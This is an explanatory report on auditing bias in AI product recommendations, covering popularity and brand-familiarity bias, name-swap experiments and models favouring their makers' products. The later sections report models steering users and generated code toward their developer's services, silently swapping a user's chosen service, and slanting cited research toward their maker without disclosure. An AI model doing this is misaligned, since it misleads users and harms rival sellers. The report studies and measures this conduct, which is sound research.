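effect of the name = rank under the substitute name − rank under the original name

A positive number means the original name helped. Monaco and colleagues call the underlying criterion "equal rank at equal content". In their experiment, a real brand ranked 0.44 places higher than an invented one in a list of five.

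The number of places gained depends on which offer the auditor renames. If a famous name is worth 0.06 of merit, it lifts B above A but leaves C in last place. The auditor would therefore find a bias of one place when renaming B and none when renaming C, even though the assistant is the same. Places also differ in value, since moving from second to first adds 0.37 of exposure, while moving from third to second adds only 0.13.

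In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) show that accurate measures of the same bias can make it look very different in size. They gave GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash sets of ten skincare products with identical specifications, one from a real brand and nine from invented ones. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials. Chance would have produced one in ten, so their index, the actual rate divided by the chance rate, reached its maximum of 10. Yet an invented brand needed a rating only about 0.075 stars higher to win half the time. Across 14,395 trials with varied products, the brand explained 1.2% of the differences in ranking, while rating, price and reviews explained 82.4%.

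An auditor who tests only identical products will therefore report a monopoly, while one who quotes the 1.2% will report almost no bias. The 1.2% depends on how widely the researchers varied the specifications, and good products in a real market may differ much less. Expressing the bias in units of quality, such as the 0.075 stars, is more informative because a seller can compare it with its actual lead in ratings. But that figure is an average over very different models. At the smallest rating advantage that Chu and Hou tested, the invented brand won 92% of the trials on GPT and 22% on Claude.

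A brand's reputation can be legitimate evidence of quality, so its name should sometimes affect the AI's judgment. The test measures the size of that effect, but the auditor must still decide how large an effect is appropriate.

### Popularity and quality

The popularity slope also requires no merit scores. Monaco and colleagues count how many answers mention each brand and fit a straight line:

mention rate = constant + slope × log₁₀(1 + monthly searches for the brand)

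The slope is the increase, in percentage points, in how often a brand appears in answers when people search for it ten times as much. It was about 0.9, or roughly one more answer in every hundred.

Suppose A, B and C have 100,000, 10,000 and 1,000 monthly searches. If the assistant names only A, the slope is 50 percentage points. If it always lists all three, the slope is zero, even if A always comes first. Because A is also the best pair, a steep slope would not prove that popularity caused the recommendation. Monaco and colleagues included only brands that at least one system had mentioned five times or more, so the slope does not cover sellers that the systems never mention.

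Where separate data on popularity and quality exist, an auditor can compare the two directly. Ibrahim and Zaki did this for restaurants recommended by AI assistants, measuring visibility by the number of Google Maps reviews and quality by the star rating. They compared the recommended restaurants with a random sample from official inspection lists and expressed the differences in standard deviations, a measure of the normal spread among restaurants, to put them on one scale. The recommended restaurants were 0.93 to 1.21 standard deviations above the sample in reviews but only 0.22 to 0.35 above it in rating, so the gap in visibility was three to five times the gap in quality. The restaurants that Google Maps itself shows for ordinary searches also had far more reviews than the sample, so much of the assistants' bias toward visible restaurants may come from there.

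### The gap for the developer's own products

Self-preferencing means that an intermediary treats its own products better than similar products of others. The own-product gap expresses this as the difference in rank that remains after the auditor has allowed for merit:

rank = effect of merit and price + gap × own product + error

where "own product" is 1 for the developer's offers and 0 for the rest. If the developer makes C and the assistant orders the offers A, C, B, then C stands one place higher than its merit warrants. If the developer makes A, the gap is zero even when A comes first every time.

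The method fails when the auditor has overlooked something that buyers care about. *A Framework for Detection, Measurement, and Welfare Analysis of Platform Bias* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2024) simulated platforms with known amounts of bias, where the auditor could see only some of what made products sell. The regression above was right in 78% of cases. It was right in only 13% of the cases where the platform had no bias, because it counted the hidden appeal of the platform's products as favouritism, or the reverse.

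Their alternative compares sales of products that hold the same rank. If the platform's own headphones sell fewer units in third place than other companies' headphones do, the platform has ranked its own too high. This test was right in 98% of the simulations and erred only by missing small biases. Reimers and Waldfogel then applied both methods to the discounted ebooks that Amazon promotes each day. Amazon's own titles ranked about 24% better than their observable features warranted and, at a given rank, sold half as many copies as other titles. Here the two methods agreed on the direction of the bias, but across data from Amazon, Expedia and Spotify they sometimes conflicted.

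Hiding the owner's identity from the ranking system doesn't solve the problem. Haupt (2026) explains in *The Self-Preferencing Prohibition as a Fairness Provision* that other features, such as who delivers the goods, can reveal the owner. The owner's products may also suit buyers better in ways the listed features miss. Haupt would let ownership influence the ranking only through an accurate prediction of what users will click or buy at each rank. To build that prediction, a platform would rank offers at random for a small share of its traffic, such as 0.01%. The same rule would apply to an AI agent's earlier decisions, including which merchants it considers and which pages it opens.

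Purchases are a weaker guide to merit when an assistant is persuasive, since users may buy the developer's headphones because the assistant praised them. When an agent buys on the user's behalf, sales can't show merit at all, because the agent's choice is the sale. An auditor would need to measure a later outcome, such as how many buyers return the product.

For AI products, published benchmark scores offer a rough measure of merit. *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations* (Dubash and Friedler, 2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank the companies' products for tasks such as coding and mathematics. The models placed their own company's products 0.2 places higher than the benchmark scores justified. Benchmarks leave out price and ease of use, so this result has the same weakness as the regression method. When *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) told models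 that they were a different company's system, their preferences followed the assigned identity. An audit should therefore include any statement in the consumer product's system prompt about who made the model.

### Repeats and different users

Consistency is easy to calculate. For two answers to the same question:

overlap = products in both answers ÷ products in either answer

For ChatGPT, as the first section reported, the average overlap between answers was only 18%. Yet *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues, 2026) found models to be extremely stable. The study put 207 questions on each topic to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 in March 2025 and repeated the whole set five times. For laptops, the correlation between the brand rankings was above 0.95, where 1 means an identical order. The two studies used different models and questions,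 but they also measured different things. Overlap between single answers matters to buyers, because a buyer can get a different shortlist each time. What matters to sellers is each brand's share of thousands of answers, which may hardly move even when the shortlists change.

Rienecker and colleagues also report how often a model's favourite brand appears among its first five recommendations. For electric cars, GPT-4o's favourite was Tesla, which appeared there in 92% of answers. A high rate can reflect a market with few serious competitors. Their comparison between regions, the logarithm of the ratio of American to European recommendations, has a similar weakness. For laptops on GPT-4o, it implies about 140 American recommendations for every European one, but Europe has few well-known laptop makers. A one-to-one ratio is not a sensible target in such a market, so they checked several topics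 against sales or outside rankings.

Equal quality of advice compares regret between groups of users:

quality gap = average regret in one group − average regret in the other

Regret is a better measure than the merit of the recommended offer, because someone in a small town may have worse options to begin with. Ibrahim and Zaki used a more basic measure, whether the recommended doctor or hospital was in the official register for the user's city. Without search, 16.3% of the doctors gpt-5.6-terra recommended were in the register in the largest third of metropolitan areas, compared with 9.5% in the smallest third. With search, the difference for doctors disappeared, but a gap remained for hospitals, at 56.6% against 48.9%. Equality by itself can be worthless, because an assistant that recommends C to everyone has a quality gap of zero however bad C is.

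### Which criteria conflict

Always ranking A first satisfies most of these criteria. The user loses nothing, every repeat gives the same answer, all commuters get equally good advice, and the developer's products gain no undeserved places. Swapping names also changes nothing, as long as merit doesn't depend on the name. It fails only the exposure criteria. To reach an exposure of 0.81, B must come first in almost half the answers, and each of those answers puts the second-best pair on top. Zero regret and proportional exposure can both hold only if merit falls as steeply as attention does, for example if B scored 0.57 and C 0.45.

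Rotation also conflicts with consistency. To reconcile the two, Singh and Joachims suggest deriving the random choice from the user's identity, so that the same person always sees the same order. B would still come first for half the commuters, but users would no longer be treated equally, because that half would always get slightly worse advice than the rest.

Zero regret conflicts with a popularity slope of zero wherever well-known products really are better, and with a name-swap effect of zero wherever the name is real evidence of reliability. It does not conflict with closing the own-product gap, which brings the ranking closer to one based on merit.

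An outsider can calculate the name-swap effect, the popularity slope, the overlap between repeats and the regional ratio without knowing which headphones are good, but none of these measures shows that a buyer received bad advice. An assistant that picked a pair at random would pass the name-swap test and have a popularity slope of zero, yet its users would lose 0.15 of merit on average. Regret, proportional exposure and the quality gap all require merit scores, as does the own-product gap unless the auditor has sales data. Official registers supply these scores for American nursing homes but not for headphones.

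Uncertain scores make one conflict easier to settle. If reviewers can measure merit only to within 0.05, they can't tell whether A or B is better, so alternating them does the user no demonstrable harm. A developer could publish that margin, rotate the offers that fall within it and rank the rest by merit. C would stay last, and B would no longer lose 37% of its exposure over a difference too small to measure.

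## Preference for brands the model already knows

A famous name can help a seller in two ways. An assistant may name well-known brands more often than less-known ones, which researchers call brand popularity bias. It may also rank a product higher in a comparison because the model recognises the brand, even when the content describing each product is identical. This is brand familiarity bias. Experiments from 2026 suggest that fame helps most in getting a brand mentioned. When the model recognises both brands in a comparison, the more famous one has no clear advantage, but an unknown brand does worse than either.

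### How known brands enter the search

If thousands of pages in a model's training data recommend Nike running shoes and three recommend a small Italian maker, the model learns to name Nike. Rienecker and colleagues suggest two further causes. Famous brands often appear beside praise or in authoritative sources, so the model associates them with quality. Developers may also train later models on feedback from users who prefer names they recognise. The researchers offer these as possible explanations for their results but did not test them.

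Web search does not necessarily correct a model's preference for brands it already knows, because the model writes its first query before it has seen any web pages. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, asked a model behind ChatGPT 651 questions about American home internet service, once without search, to see which brands it recommended from memory, and repeatedly with search. The model included a brand in its search queries in 67% of cases if it had recommended that brand from memory, and in 11% otherwise. Among pages at the same position in the search results, those from websites it had named from memory had 1.6 times the odds of being cited. Known brands are also larger and have more written about them, so these figures do not prove that the model's memory caused the differences.

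Search matters more when the model knows few of the brands. Chen and Koudas repeated the exercise with 55 questions about proposal-writing software for architects, engineers and builders, a market of small companies. The model named the companies from memory for only 2% to 16% of the questions. It included a brand name in 3% of its search queries, compared with 28% for home internet, and instead got the names from its first results. The odds that an answer named one of these companies were 40 times higher when it cited an independent page that mentioned the company. For the large internet companies, which were often named without such a page, the odds were only four times higher.

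### The Italian audit

Monaco and colleagues measured popularity bias across a wider range of products. They based 80 questions, such as which motorbike insurance to choose, on search terms that Italians type into Google and that name no brand. Insurance, travel, sport, and fashion and beauty had 20 questions each. They put every question to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar, with search on and off. They asked each question alone and after each of three short descriptions of a buyer, and repeated everything ten times, which produced 19,200 answers, all from 14 October 2026. They compared how often the answers named each of 1,176 brands with how often Italians search for that brand on Google.

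More popular brands appeared significantly more often in 23 of the 24 combinations of engine, sector and search setting. The average brand in the most popular fifth appeared in 1.2% to 5.3% of answers, depending on the engine, while the average brand in the least popular fifth appeared in under 1%. With search on, the engines named and cited brands in the most popular fifth 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand in the same sector.

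Some of this gap may arise because famous brands often sell more kinds of product, so even a neutral assistant would name them more often. The rates cover all the answers in a sector, including those about products that the brand doesn't sell. Adidas can appear in answers about both trekking shoes and padel rackets, but a company that makes only treadmills can appear only in answers about treadmills.

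Search barely changed the overall result. A brand with ten times as many Google searches appeared in 0.87 more answers per hundred with search off and 0.89 more with search on. Some categories differed a lot from this average, though. Searching made GPT favour popular brands more for insurance, where the figure rose from 0.71 to 1.52, but less for travel, where it fell from 0.70 to 0.54.

The first query explains part of this bias. In travel, it already contained 45% of the most popular brands that GPT later named, but only 7% of the least popular. In insurance, the figures were 8% and 1%. The first query contained too few insurers to account for most of the bias in that sector. The pages that GPT retrieved may have favoured large insurers.

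It is hard to tell whether a recommendation came from the model's memory or from the web. Chen and Koudas found that when ChatGPT named a brand that the user had not mentioned, no cited page supported the mention in 46% of cases. Monaco and colleagues found the brand's name in at least one source for 95.5% of GPT's mentions. The figures are compatible, because Monaco and colleagues checked every page the search returned, while Chen and Koudas checked only the few that the answer cited. The two studies also used different versions of GPT. Even a match doesn't prove that the web suggested the brand, since a model that searches for "Nike running shoes" will find pages about Nike.

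### The same page under another name

An audit can't separate the effect of a brand's name from that of its products, so Monaco and colleagues also ran an experiment with search switched off. They chose 24 of the questions and collected five real product pages for each. Four models, the three from the audit and DeepSeek-V3.2, ranked the five pages. The researchers then changed the names on one page that had ranked near the middle. For running shoes, this was an Asics page, and other versions carried the same text under the name of Nike, which Italians search for more, Mizuno, which they search for less, or Kervino, which does not exist. The researchers varied the order so that each page appeared equally often in every position.

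The page had an average rank of 3.21 under its true brand and product name and 3.65 under an invented brand and product, where 1 is best. The table shows the effect of each change across 38,400 rankings.

| Change to the page | Places gained | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| True brand and product instead of invented ones | 0.44 | Yes |
| True product name instead of an invented one, under the true brand | 0.14 | Yes |
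| Less popular real brand instead of an invented brand | 0.19 | Yes |
| More popular real brand instead of a less popular one | 0.05 | No |
| Rewritten text with the same facts | 0.02 | No |

All four models favoured the true brand, by between 0.24 places (DeepSeek) and 0.57 places (GPT). The advantage was largest in fashion and beauty, at 0.68 places, and smallest in sport, at 0.26. The average was less than half a place, but the effect on some sellers was much larger. With the original text, the true name raised Montblanc perfume, the insurer Allianz Direct and the tour operator Veratour by more than 1.3 places each.

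Among real brands, popularity made little difference. The more popular brand gained 0.05 places on average, with a margin of error from a loss of 0.11 to a gain of 0.22, so a modest advantage is still possible. Even so, the popular brands' lead in the audit more likely came mainly from the models recalling them sooner, or finding more about them, than from the way the models compared pages.

Sellers cannot make up for an unknown name by rewriting their pages without changing the facts. The researchers tested three styles of rewriting, which put the decisive facts first under short headings, made the text more fluent, or made it sound authoritative. A second model checked that no fact had changed. The margin of error rules out an average gain above 0.05 places. Invented evidence can produce much larger gains, as the section on persuasive wording explains.

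### Brands that never come up

The Italian audit included only brands that at least one engine had named several times. Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), in *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, started from a list of 533 brands instead, so they could also count those that never appeared. They sorted the brands into five levels of prominence, using sources such as software rankings, start-up databases and company registers. They ran 215 buying questions from 19 sectors about 37,000 times in total, mostly on GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

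In one Claude set-up, category leaders such as Salesforce appeared in the search material for 77% of the questions about their sector, compared with 23% for mid-market brands, 8% for specialists and 3% for regional companies. Across all runs, 48% of the specialists and 52% of the regional companies never appeared.

Once the models had found a brand, its chances of being recommended were more equal to those of other brands. The models recommended category leaders in 25% to 41% of the cases where they had found them, and specialists in 25% to 36%. Established challengers, one level below the leaders, did better than both, at 37% to 52%. This agrees with the name-swap experiment, in which popularity made little difference once the models were comparing real brands. Regional companies were an exception, at only 13% to 26%.

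All four authors work for Unusual, which has a commercial interest in these findings. According to its profile at the start-up investor Y Combinator, the company helps brands change what AI systems think of them, and SiliconANGLE (2026) describes its business as brand alignment and visibility in AI models. The paper recommends a kind of marketing for brands at each level, so its finding that half of small brands are invisible also advertises the company's services.

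Two choices in the method probably widen the gap, though this does not make the counts wrong. A brand counts as relevant whenever the question concerns its sector, so a French accounting company can count as missing from an answer to a British buyer. Jack and colleagues acknowledge that regional brands appear much more often when the question names their region. They also took many of the leading brands from rankings by G2, one of the review sites the models retrieve, so they partly measured whether brands on G2's lists appear in searches that find G2.

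### Country of origin and the recipient's gender

Popularity also varies by country, and training text that is mostly in English will contain more about American brands. Rienecker and colleagues looked for an effect on recommendations using ChoiceEval, a test with 2,070 questions on ten topics, written for nine types of buyer, such as people who are on a tight budget or care about the environment. The researchers asked the questions in English from Sweden and sorted the recommendations by the country where each company or institution is based.

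GPT-4o favoured American names over European ones in all eight topics that allowed the comparison, and over Asian ones in seven. It recommended about four American running-shoe brands for every European one. Gemini 1.5 Flash showed a similar pattern. DeepSeek-V3, from China, leaned less towards the United States on average, and Rienecker and colleagues suggest that different training data could explain this. But the difference varied by topic. DeepSeek recommended about 13 American universities for every European one, compared with GPT-4o's nine, and the two models had almost the same ratio for hotel chains. Much of the difference in their averages comes from weekend trips, for which DeepSeek preferred European cities.

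Market size explains only some of the American lead. Four of the ten best-selling running-shoe brands and four of the top ten universities in the QS ranking are American, yet the models recommended mostly American names in both topics. The evidence from weekend trips is much weaker. Nine of GPT-4o's top ten cities were in the United States, and the researchers compare this with the cities that attract the most international visitors, which are mostly in Asia. But people rarely cross an ocean for a weekend, and a question in English that gives no location may well come from an American. The recommendations may therefore reflect an assumption about the user's country, which would be wrong for a user in Sweden but is different from a judgment that American cities are better. Monaco and colleagues cite a later audit in which models from the United States, Europe and China all favoured domestic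 brands, and stating the user's location could shift the rankings.

The gift's recipient also affects which brands appear. *Gender Bias in Large Language Model Brand Recommendations* covers 1,279 requests for gift ideas made to Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok-4-1 between December 2025 and February 2026. For Christmas gifts, the models named 28% to 61% fewer brands when the recipient was a woman or girl. For Valentine's Day gifts, Gemini named 8.8% more brands for women than for men.

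The study attributes the difference to product categories. The recipient's gender influences which kinds of gift the model considers, and different kinds come from different brands. 69 brands appeared for only one gender. A seller of one of these brands can lose half its possible customers before any comparison starts. The effect on buyers is less clear, because a shorter list of brands is not necessarily worse and the study did not measure whether the gifts suited the recipients.

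### Whether a famous name is evidence of quality

A developer could defend these preferences by arguing that a brand's name gives the buyer useful information. A product page contains only the seller's claims, which can't show whether the shoes will last or the insurer will pay. A brand with millions of customers has a record, which the model may have absorbed from reviews and complaints, and an unknown brand has none. On this view, ranking Kervino below Asics is ordinary caution. Monaco and colleagues accept that established brands often have better quality control and more satisfied customers.

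Some evidence supports this defence by showing that models do more than favour well-known brands. Chen and Koudas wrote product descriptions of equal length and asked models to choose the best three out of five, with the brand names either hidden or shown. When the names were shown, Spectrum, an internet company known for cable, reached ChatGPT's top three 33 percentage points less often on questions about fibre connections and similar services. Google Fiber gained 12 points, and Loopio, a small software company, gained 16. The model seems to associate specific qualities with each company, and for Spectrum these associations outweighed any benefit from being well known.

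But models also use names that can't be evidence of anything. In another version of the experiment, Chen and Koudas told the model that they had assigned the names at random and that the names carried no information, so a careful adviser would have ignored them. The same description still reached ChatGPT's top three 80% of the time under one name and 39% under another.

Caution should also matter most for products that buyers can't judge before they buy. Chu and Hou tested this by repeating their skincare experiment, in which identical products carried real or invented brand names, with USB cables and AA batteries. Buyers can learn much more from a battery's specifications than from a face cream's, so the name should have mattered less. Yet the invented brand won only 0.8% of comparisons between identical products, compared with 4.6% for skincare. The two products in each comparison also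 had the same customer rating and number of reviews, so the page already contained some evidence of each brand's record.

A brand's fame is an especially poor guide to a product when it comes from a different product. For two of the Italian questions about perfume, the most searched-for brand in the experiment was Zara, which most people look up for clothes. A preference for established brands can also reinforce itself, because the next model has less data about newcomers that assistants do not recommend.

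The defence justifies a modest advantage for brands with a good record in the product's category. That advantage would need to shrink when the page includes independent evidence, such as laboratory tests or thousands of reviews. To show that the advantage is deserved, a developer would have to find that products from the brands its model favours have fewer returns or complaints than other brands' products with the same specifications. Neither name-swap experiment compared returns or complaints.

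### What a name swap can and cannot separate

A name swap rules out several explanations that the audits leave open, such as better products, wider ranges and more web pages. It doesn't show what about the name changes the ranking. A real brand's name carries everything the model has learned about the company, including how often it appears in the training data and what people say about it. Chu and Hou acknowledge that their experiment measures these effects together.

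Swapping a real brand for an invented one also cannot easily show whether a model rewards the known name or penalizes the unknown one. Chu and Hou argue against a penalty because an invented brand needs only a slightly better rating to win. They also found that, at the smallest rating advantage, the invented brand won 43% of comparisons against the cable maker Anker and 67% against the battery maker Duracell. If the models only penalized unknown names, it should not have mattered so much which real brand the invented one faced, although cables and batteries may differ in other ways. The small rating advantage needed to win rules out a large penalty but not a small one. The Italian results would fit a small penalty well, since any real brand beat the invented one and extra popularity added little.

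An invented brand is also an imperfect stand-in for a real newcomer. Kervino has no website, reviews or stockists, and the models could not have looked for them with search off. A real start-up could do better if a search turned up good reviews, or worse if it never reached the comparison. Monaco and colleagues propose turning search on and testing real companies founded after the model's training data ends.

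The text of a page may reveal the brand even when the name is removed. When Monaco and colleagues removed all the names and asked the models to guess the brand, they were right 38% of the time. The models identified both pages from the skincare brand The Ordinary every time. Recognition doesn't seem to have distorted the main result, because the true brand's advantage was no larger on the pages that the models recognised. It did affect the result for product names. A true product name gave an advantage of 0.24 places on the more recognisable pages but only 0.03 on the others.

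### Remedies that researchers have tested

Telling the model to ignore brand names would be the simplest remedy, but ChatGPT's model failed to ignore them in the experiment with random names. The gap between the best and worst names was smaller for Gemini's model, at 18 percentage points.

Hiding the names works better but has limits. From the facts alone, the models could still identify the large internet companies well above chance. ChatGPT's model did so in about 30% of attempts and Gemini's in about 54%. They never identified the small software companies. Hiding names is therefore least effective for famous brands, which are the ones that raise the concern. It also removes any useful information that a brand's reputation carries. A developer could instead rank the offers without names and then add a separate reliability score based on data that outsiders could check, such as return rates.

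Changing how the model judges offers cannot help a company that the search missed, but a different search tool may. Jack and colleagues gave the models two outside search services, Exa and Brave, as alternatives to the built-in ones. Of the specialist brands that appeared anywhere, 60% appeared only through these services. But a new search method can introduce its own distortions. Chu and Hou built a small system that ranked products by how closely their descriptions matched the buyer's request. The famous skincare brands ranked near the bottom, at an average position of 8.5 out of ten. The model never recommended the famous brand when it received only the top five products, but chose it every time when it received all ten.

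Buyers can reduce the bias a little by describing themselves. In the Italian audit, a brand with ten times as many Google searches appeared in 0.98 more answers per hundred when the question stood alone, and in 0.80 to 0.89 more when a short buyer profile came first. One profile described a parent of young children who had just taken up sport and wanted to spend as little as possible. The drop was significant for two of the three profiles. A profile gives the model something to match besides the product category, and it also changes the model's search queries. In three of the four sectors, when the profile described a buyer who wanted the lowest price, as two of them did, the queries included words about price in 86% to 96% of cases, up from between 25% and 46%.

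Category leaders may keep their places even when the buyer's profile changes. In *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (2026), a companion study from Unusual, only 20% to 29% of the recommended leaders changed with the profile. Up to 75% of the recommended mid-market brands changed, but some of that is chance, because repeating an identical question changed 39% to 50% of all recommendations.

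Jack and colleagues found that follow-up questions hardly increased how often specialist and regional companies appeared. In 750 conversations, a second AI system played the buyer and asked GPT-5.4 mini three follow-up questions, mostly for details about the brands in the first answer. The researchers did not have the buyer ask directly for lesser-known alternatives, which a real shopper could easily do.

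## Preference for the products of the model's own maker

When an assistant compares products, one of the sellers may be the company that built it. For example, Google's assistants can recommend Chrome, and ChatGPT can recommend itself. Researchers have found models from Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic favouring their makers, but a developer's models may do so on one task and stay neutral on another. Most of the experiments cannot identify the cause, which could be a deliberate instruction, a built-in connection to the developer's products or an unintended effect of training.

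### Instructions, integrations and training

A developer could write an instruction to favour its own products into the system prompt, or reward favourable answers in training, but it would not always gain from doing so. *Dynamic Recommendation Bias* (Drugov and Jeon, 2026) models a subscription service that, like Netflix, offers both its own and outside content. Steering subscribers towards its own content improves the service's bargaining position in the next negotiation with an outside supplier, but steering them towards whatever is likely to be better makes the subscription more valuable. The service may therefore end up favouring either its own content or other companies'.

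Ong's *How AI coding agents choose your stack* describes the extracted system prompts of Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex as minimal and neutral about tools. This is some evidence against hidden instructions to favor the maker's products, but a system prompt doesn't show what the developer rewarded in training.

An AI agent can favour its developer's products because it is integrated with them, even if nobody instructed it to praise them. The research group Amplifying (2026) asked OpenAI's agent Dots and Meta's Muse to build the same app. Dots published it through OpenAI's own platform, ChatGPT Sites, which runs on Cloudflare's infrastructure. Muse built local servers and had trouble making the app public. The user of Dots gets a working app sooner, but rival hosting companies lose a customer who never compared their services.

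Training could produce a preference that nobody intended. Google, for example, may have more and better code examples for its own services than for Amazon's, and may use them to train Gemini. The remedy depends on the cause. A developer can quickly delete a biased instruction and could open an integration to rivals, but it can't remove a preference that came from training by deleting a single line.

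### Why a raw gap proves little

The simplest evidence comes from comparing how often different assistants recommend the same company. Everything PR's *Every Major AI Assistant Recommends Its Parent Company More Than Rivals Do* reports figures from 5W, a communications firm that ran 32,200 prompts about the AI industry. ChatGPT recommended OpenAI 2.0 times as often as rival assistants did. The ratio was 1.7 for Gemini and Google DeepMind, and 1.2 for Claude and Anthropic.

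Better products alone would not explain these ratios, because rival assistants should recommend a better product too. But the rivals may favour their own makers, which would inflate the ratios. Suppose a neutral assistant would recommend OpenAI in 30% of answers. If ChatGPT recommends it in 40% and its rivals in 20%, the ratio is 2.0, although ChatGPT is only a third above the neutral rate.

Other checks don't compare a company's assistants with anyone else's. *Is Gemini Biased Toward Google?* (2026), a small study by the marketing firm Rankability, put shopping questions to Google's AI Overviews, AI Mode and Gemini. The assistants named Chrome the best browser, Gmail the best email service and Google the best search engine. An assistant with no ties to Google might well have answered the same way, since all three products are so popular. When the question mentioned privacy, the assistants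 recommended Brave or Proton Mail instead, and one answer criticised Chrome for tracking its users. They also didn't name Gemini the best chatbot, and they usually placed iPhones or Samsung phones above Google's Pixel.

A gap can also come from differences between the offers that the researcher overlooked. Pinggy's *What AI coding agents pick for your stack* describes a test in which the email service Mailgun repeatedly lost to its rival Postmark after the agents read that Mailgun's free plan had a one-day retention limit. The test came from Armature, which sells services that help software companies get picked by such agents. If an agent's developer had owned Postmark, a simple count of the agent's picks would have looked like favouritism.

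New AI products are particularly hard to compare fairly, because a model's training data may predate rivals' latest releases, while the model's developer may have taught it about the developer's own. Old data can also work against the developer. In *LLM Whisperer* (2024), Google's Gemma recommended a Google language model in only 2.56% of its answers, while Meta's Llama models did so in at least 7.84%. Gemma seemed to favour Google more than Llama did for phones and search engines, but the study found no overall bias towards the parent company.

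The audit by Dubash and Friedler goes further because it allowed for benchmark scores and still found an advantage of 0.2 places, equivalent to gaining one place in every fifth answer. The prompts covered coding, mathematics, scientific reasoning, general knowledge and operational tasks. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all favoured their own company's products, but the size of the bias varied substantially and was largest in OpenAI's models. Outdated knowledge alone would not lead all three to favour their own company's products, but it could if each developer had taught its models mainly about its own new releases.

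### Which services models choose when writing code

Generated code provides better evidence, partly because it names the services it uses. If a programmer asks for a program that turns speech into text, the model often has to choose which company's service to use, and the programmer may later have to pay that company.

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) begin *The Invisible Hand* with a case in which one of them asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to fix a program that used Dragonfly, an open-source speech tool. Gemini rewrote the program to use Google Speech Recognition, a paid service. Given the same request, GPT-3.5 Turbo fixed the bug and left Dragonfly in place.

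They then tested seven models on 30 kinds of programming task. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all offered suitable services for 15 of these, and Gemini preferred Google's in eight. Most of the other models tended to prefer Amazon's. However, Meta's Llama also preferred Google to Amazon, so choosing Google isn't in itself a sign of self-preference. Market share doesn't explain the choices. Microsoft had 23% of the cloud market, but only 2% of the code that the models wrote for cloud hosting used its service.

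When the user supplied existing code, the models replaced the service it used with another company's in 2% of answers. In a human study, 87% of participants did not notice the change. On a smaller set of prompts, which included many known to trigger replacements, asking the models to be fair raised the average replacement rate from 30% to 44%. Telling them to keep the particular service cut it to 10%.

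Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, added the comparison that the earlier study lacked. They tested ten models from companies with ties to a cloud business, and three from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, which had no such ties. Their measure of bias is:

bias = how often a model chooses its maker's services − how often the three unaffiliated models choose them

The measure removes preferences that all models share. In one task, the program had to pass messages by a method called pub/sub. Every model except Amazon's used Google Cloud Pub/Sub, perhaps because the product shares its name with the method. Amazon's models used Amazon's own service. By this measure, Amazon's models show bias on this task but Google's do not.

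Across 20 tasks, six of the ten affiliated models significantly favoured their makers when writing a single piece of code. The bias was usually larger when they built a ten-file project as agents. The table gives the difference from the unaffiliated models in percentage points.

| Model | Single piece of code | Agent building a project |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | +18.8 | +39.2 |
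| Nova Pro (Amazon) | +12.2 | +30.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini (OpenAI) | +7.9 | +18.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | below zero | +16.3 |

The result for OpenAI is harder to interpret because Catal and colleagues counted Microsoft's cloud services as part of OpenAI's family. OpenAI is a close partner of Microsoft but does not own those services.

Early choices also tended to spread through a project. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google for the first file in 75.6% of its projects. In those projects, it also chose Google's services 90.3% of the time in four later files with unrelated jobs, such as translating text. That may be sensible, since a single supplier means one account and one bill, but it turns a small initial preference into a much larger volume of business. The measure does not show whether unaffiliated models do the same.

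Showing the models a list of documented alternatives did not reliably reduce their bias. In agent projects, it cut Nova Pro's bias from 51.0 points to 10.6 but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 13.1 to 19.6.

The agents ran in OpenCode, an open-source tool that none of these companies owns, so the hidden prompt and built-in connections of a developer's own app can't explain the results. Training is the most likely cause. Catal and colleagues caution that their results are not evidence of intent or of causal self-preferencing. The competing services also differ in popularity and maturity, and the comparison with unaffiliated models only partly corrects for these differences.

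### Changing only the company's name

Pinkowish's *LLMs Play Favorites* asked four models to recommend a provider to a fictional company that needed to buy access to an AI model. The proposals were identical except for the provider's name, which was Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or the Chinese company Z.ai, and their order rotated. The two OpenAI models picked OpenAI unusually often, even though the prompt didn't say who had made them. OpenAI's fame doesn't obviously explain this, since Pinkowish singles out these two models from the four. Telling a model who had made it also changed which company it recommended.

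Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, found almost the opposite pattern in other kinds of advice. They asked models how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst within five years and mentioned that the user was considering investing in a particular AI company. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic. GPT models showed no difference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly less favourable when the company was Google.

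A model could reasonably have taken this as a question about the named company's prospects. So the researchers also showed models a sceptical tweet that merely tagged one company, then asked whether any company would reach human-level AI with language models. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still gave answers more favourable to Anthropic's business when the tweet tagged Anthropic.

The bias can also affect which evidence a model presents. In another test, the user had to choose between an interesting job and a better-paid but duller one, and asked for relevant research. When Anthropic was offering the new job, 50% of Claude Fable 5's answers cited a paper arguing that employees can reshape their jobs to make them more meaningful, compared with 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. Claude Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict of interest in about 55% of the answers about an Anthropic offer,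 while most other models mentioned one in under 1% of cases.

Betley and colleagues developed their tests mainly on Claude models, so the results may make Claude look worse than its rivals. No developer's models were the most biased in every study. OpenAI's were the most biased in the audit by Dubash and Friedler, Google's in generated code, and Anthropic's in the tests by Betley and colleagues. A buyer can't assume that a model that is neutral about investments will also be neutral about cloud services.

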